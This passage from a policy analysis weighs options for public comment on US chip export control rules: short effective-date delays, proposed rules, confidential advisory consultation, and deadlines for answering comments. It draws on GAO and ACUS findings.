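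One option is a short delay before a rule takes effect, like the month BIS allowed in October 2023. That delay gave companies time to prepare and gave Nvidia time to speed up its deliveries. But comments were originally due a month after the rules took effect, so BIS had almost no chance to use them before then.

BIS could instead set a first deadline of ten days for reporting errors and use the rest of the month to fix them. A toolmaker might well have spotted that BIS had written kilopascals instead of pascals. Ten days would be too short to collect evidence that a threshold was in the wrong place, and buyers would get just as much warning as before.

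BIS could also propose rules before putting them into effect when stockpiling is not a danger, as it already does for some controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists a planned final rule on radiation-hardened chips that BIS had proposed in March 2024. It also lists a proposed rule to restrict exports to military and intelligence users and Americans' support for those users, so BIS has been willing to take comments first even on a new restriction. In the chip rules, the meaning of "headquartered" looks like a good candidate for this approach.

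Proposing a definition first can be risky because definitions often decide who can buy. When BIS redefined an advanced memory chip, it changed which factories could get equipment only under license. If it had published a draft first, the newly covered factories would have known to order quickly. Even advance notice of the Foundry rule's checks, which look like paperwork, could have led a dishonest chip designer to place orders before they began. Proposals also delay relief. If in October 2023 BIS had only proposed to exempt EAR99 goods, suppliers of screws and tubing would have gone on needing licenses while it read another round of comments.

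Confidential consultation lets BIS get advice on a rule without warning the public that it is coming. Before issuing the rules, BIS asked its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, which includes people from industry and government, how to minimize disruption to the market. It also talked to experts at companies and other agencies, and GAO reports that BIS used public comments on emerging technology from 2018. But the first rule relied on the undefined term "technology node", which BIS had to define a year later. A small group also cannot know every business that a broad rule will affect, and the crystal-puller supplier may not have been represented.

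Consultation also gives some companies early knowledge that their competitors lack. ACUS recommends that an agency explain in the rule what outreach it did beforehand, and disclose private contacts with interested parties during any outreach after the rule is issued. That would let outsiders see whom the agency had heard from, but only once the rule was in force.

The last option is to keep immediate effect but set a deadline for answering comments. If the deadline had been nine months after comments closed, BIS would have met it for the October 2022 rule with about two weeks to spare. The deadline for the October 2023 rules would have fallen in October 2024, when BIS was still reviewing unanswered comments, according to GAO.

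ACUS asked only that agencies publish the final rule as quickly as their resources and priorities allow. The White House budget office took a similar view in 2012, when GAO wanted it to issue guidance encouraging agencies to respond. The office replied that the timing and extent of a response should depend on the rule and on the agency's resources and competing priorities. GAO answered that a response need not be expensive, since an agency could just post a summary on Regulations.gov.

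It is also hard to decide what should happen when an agency misses the deadline. Without a penalty, the deadline may have little effect. Congress already requires a 60-day wait before most major rules take effect, and GAO's *Agencies and Congress Could Improve Implementation of 60-Day Delay for Major Rules* (2026) found that agencies had published inconsistent dates for 119 of 462 such rules. If the control lapsed instead, Chinese buyers could plan their orders around the date, recreating the problem that immediate effect was meant to avoid.

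A deadline only for answering comments, with the control staying in force, would avoid that danger, but the time pressure could make the answers worse. BIS took more than eight months to answer comments on the equipment controls and still had to revise its answers on four of the 63 topics the following April.
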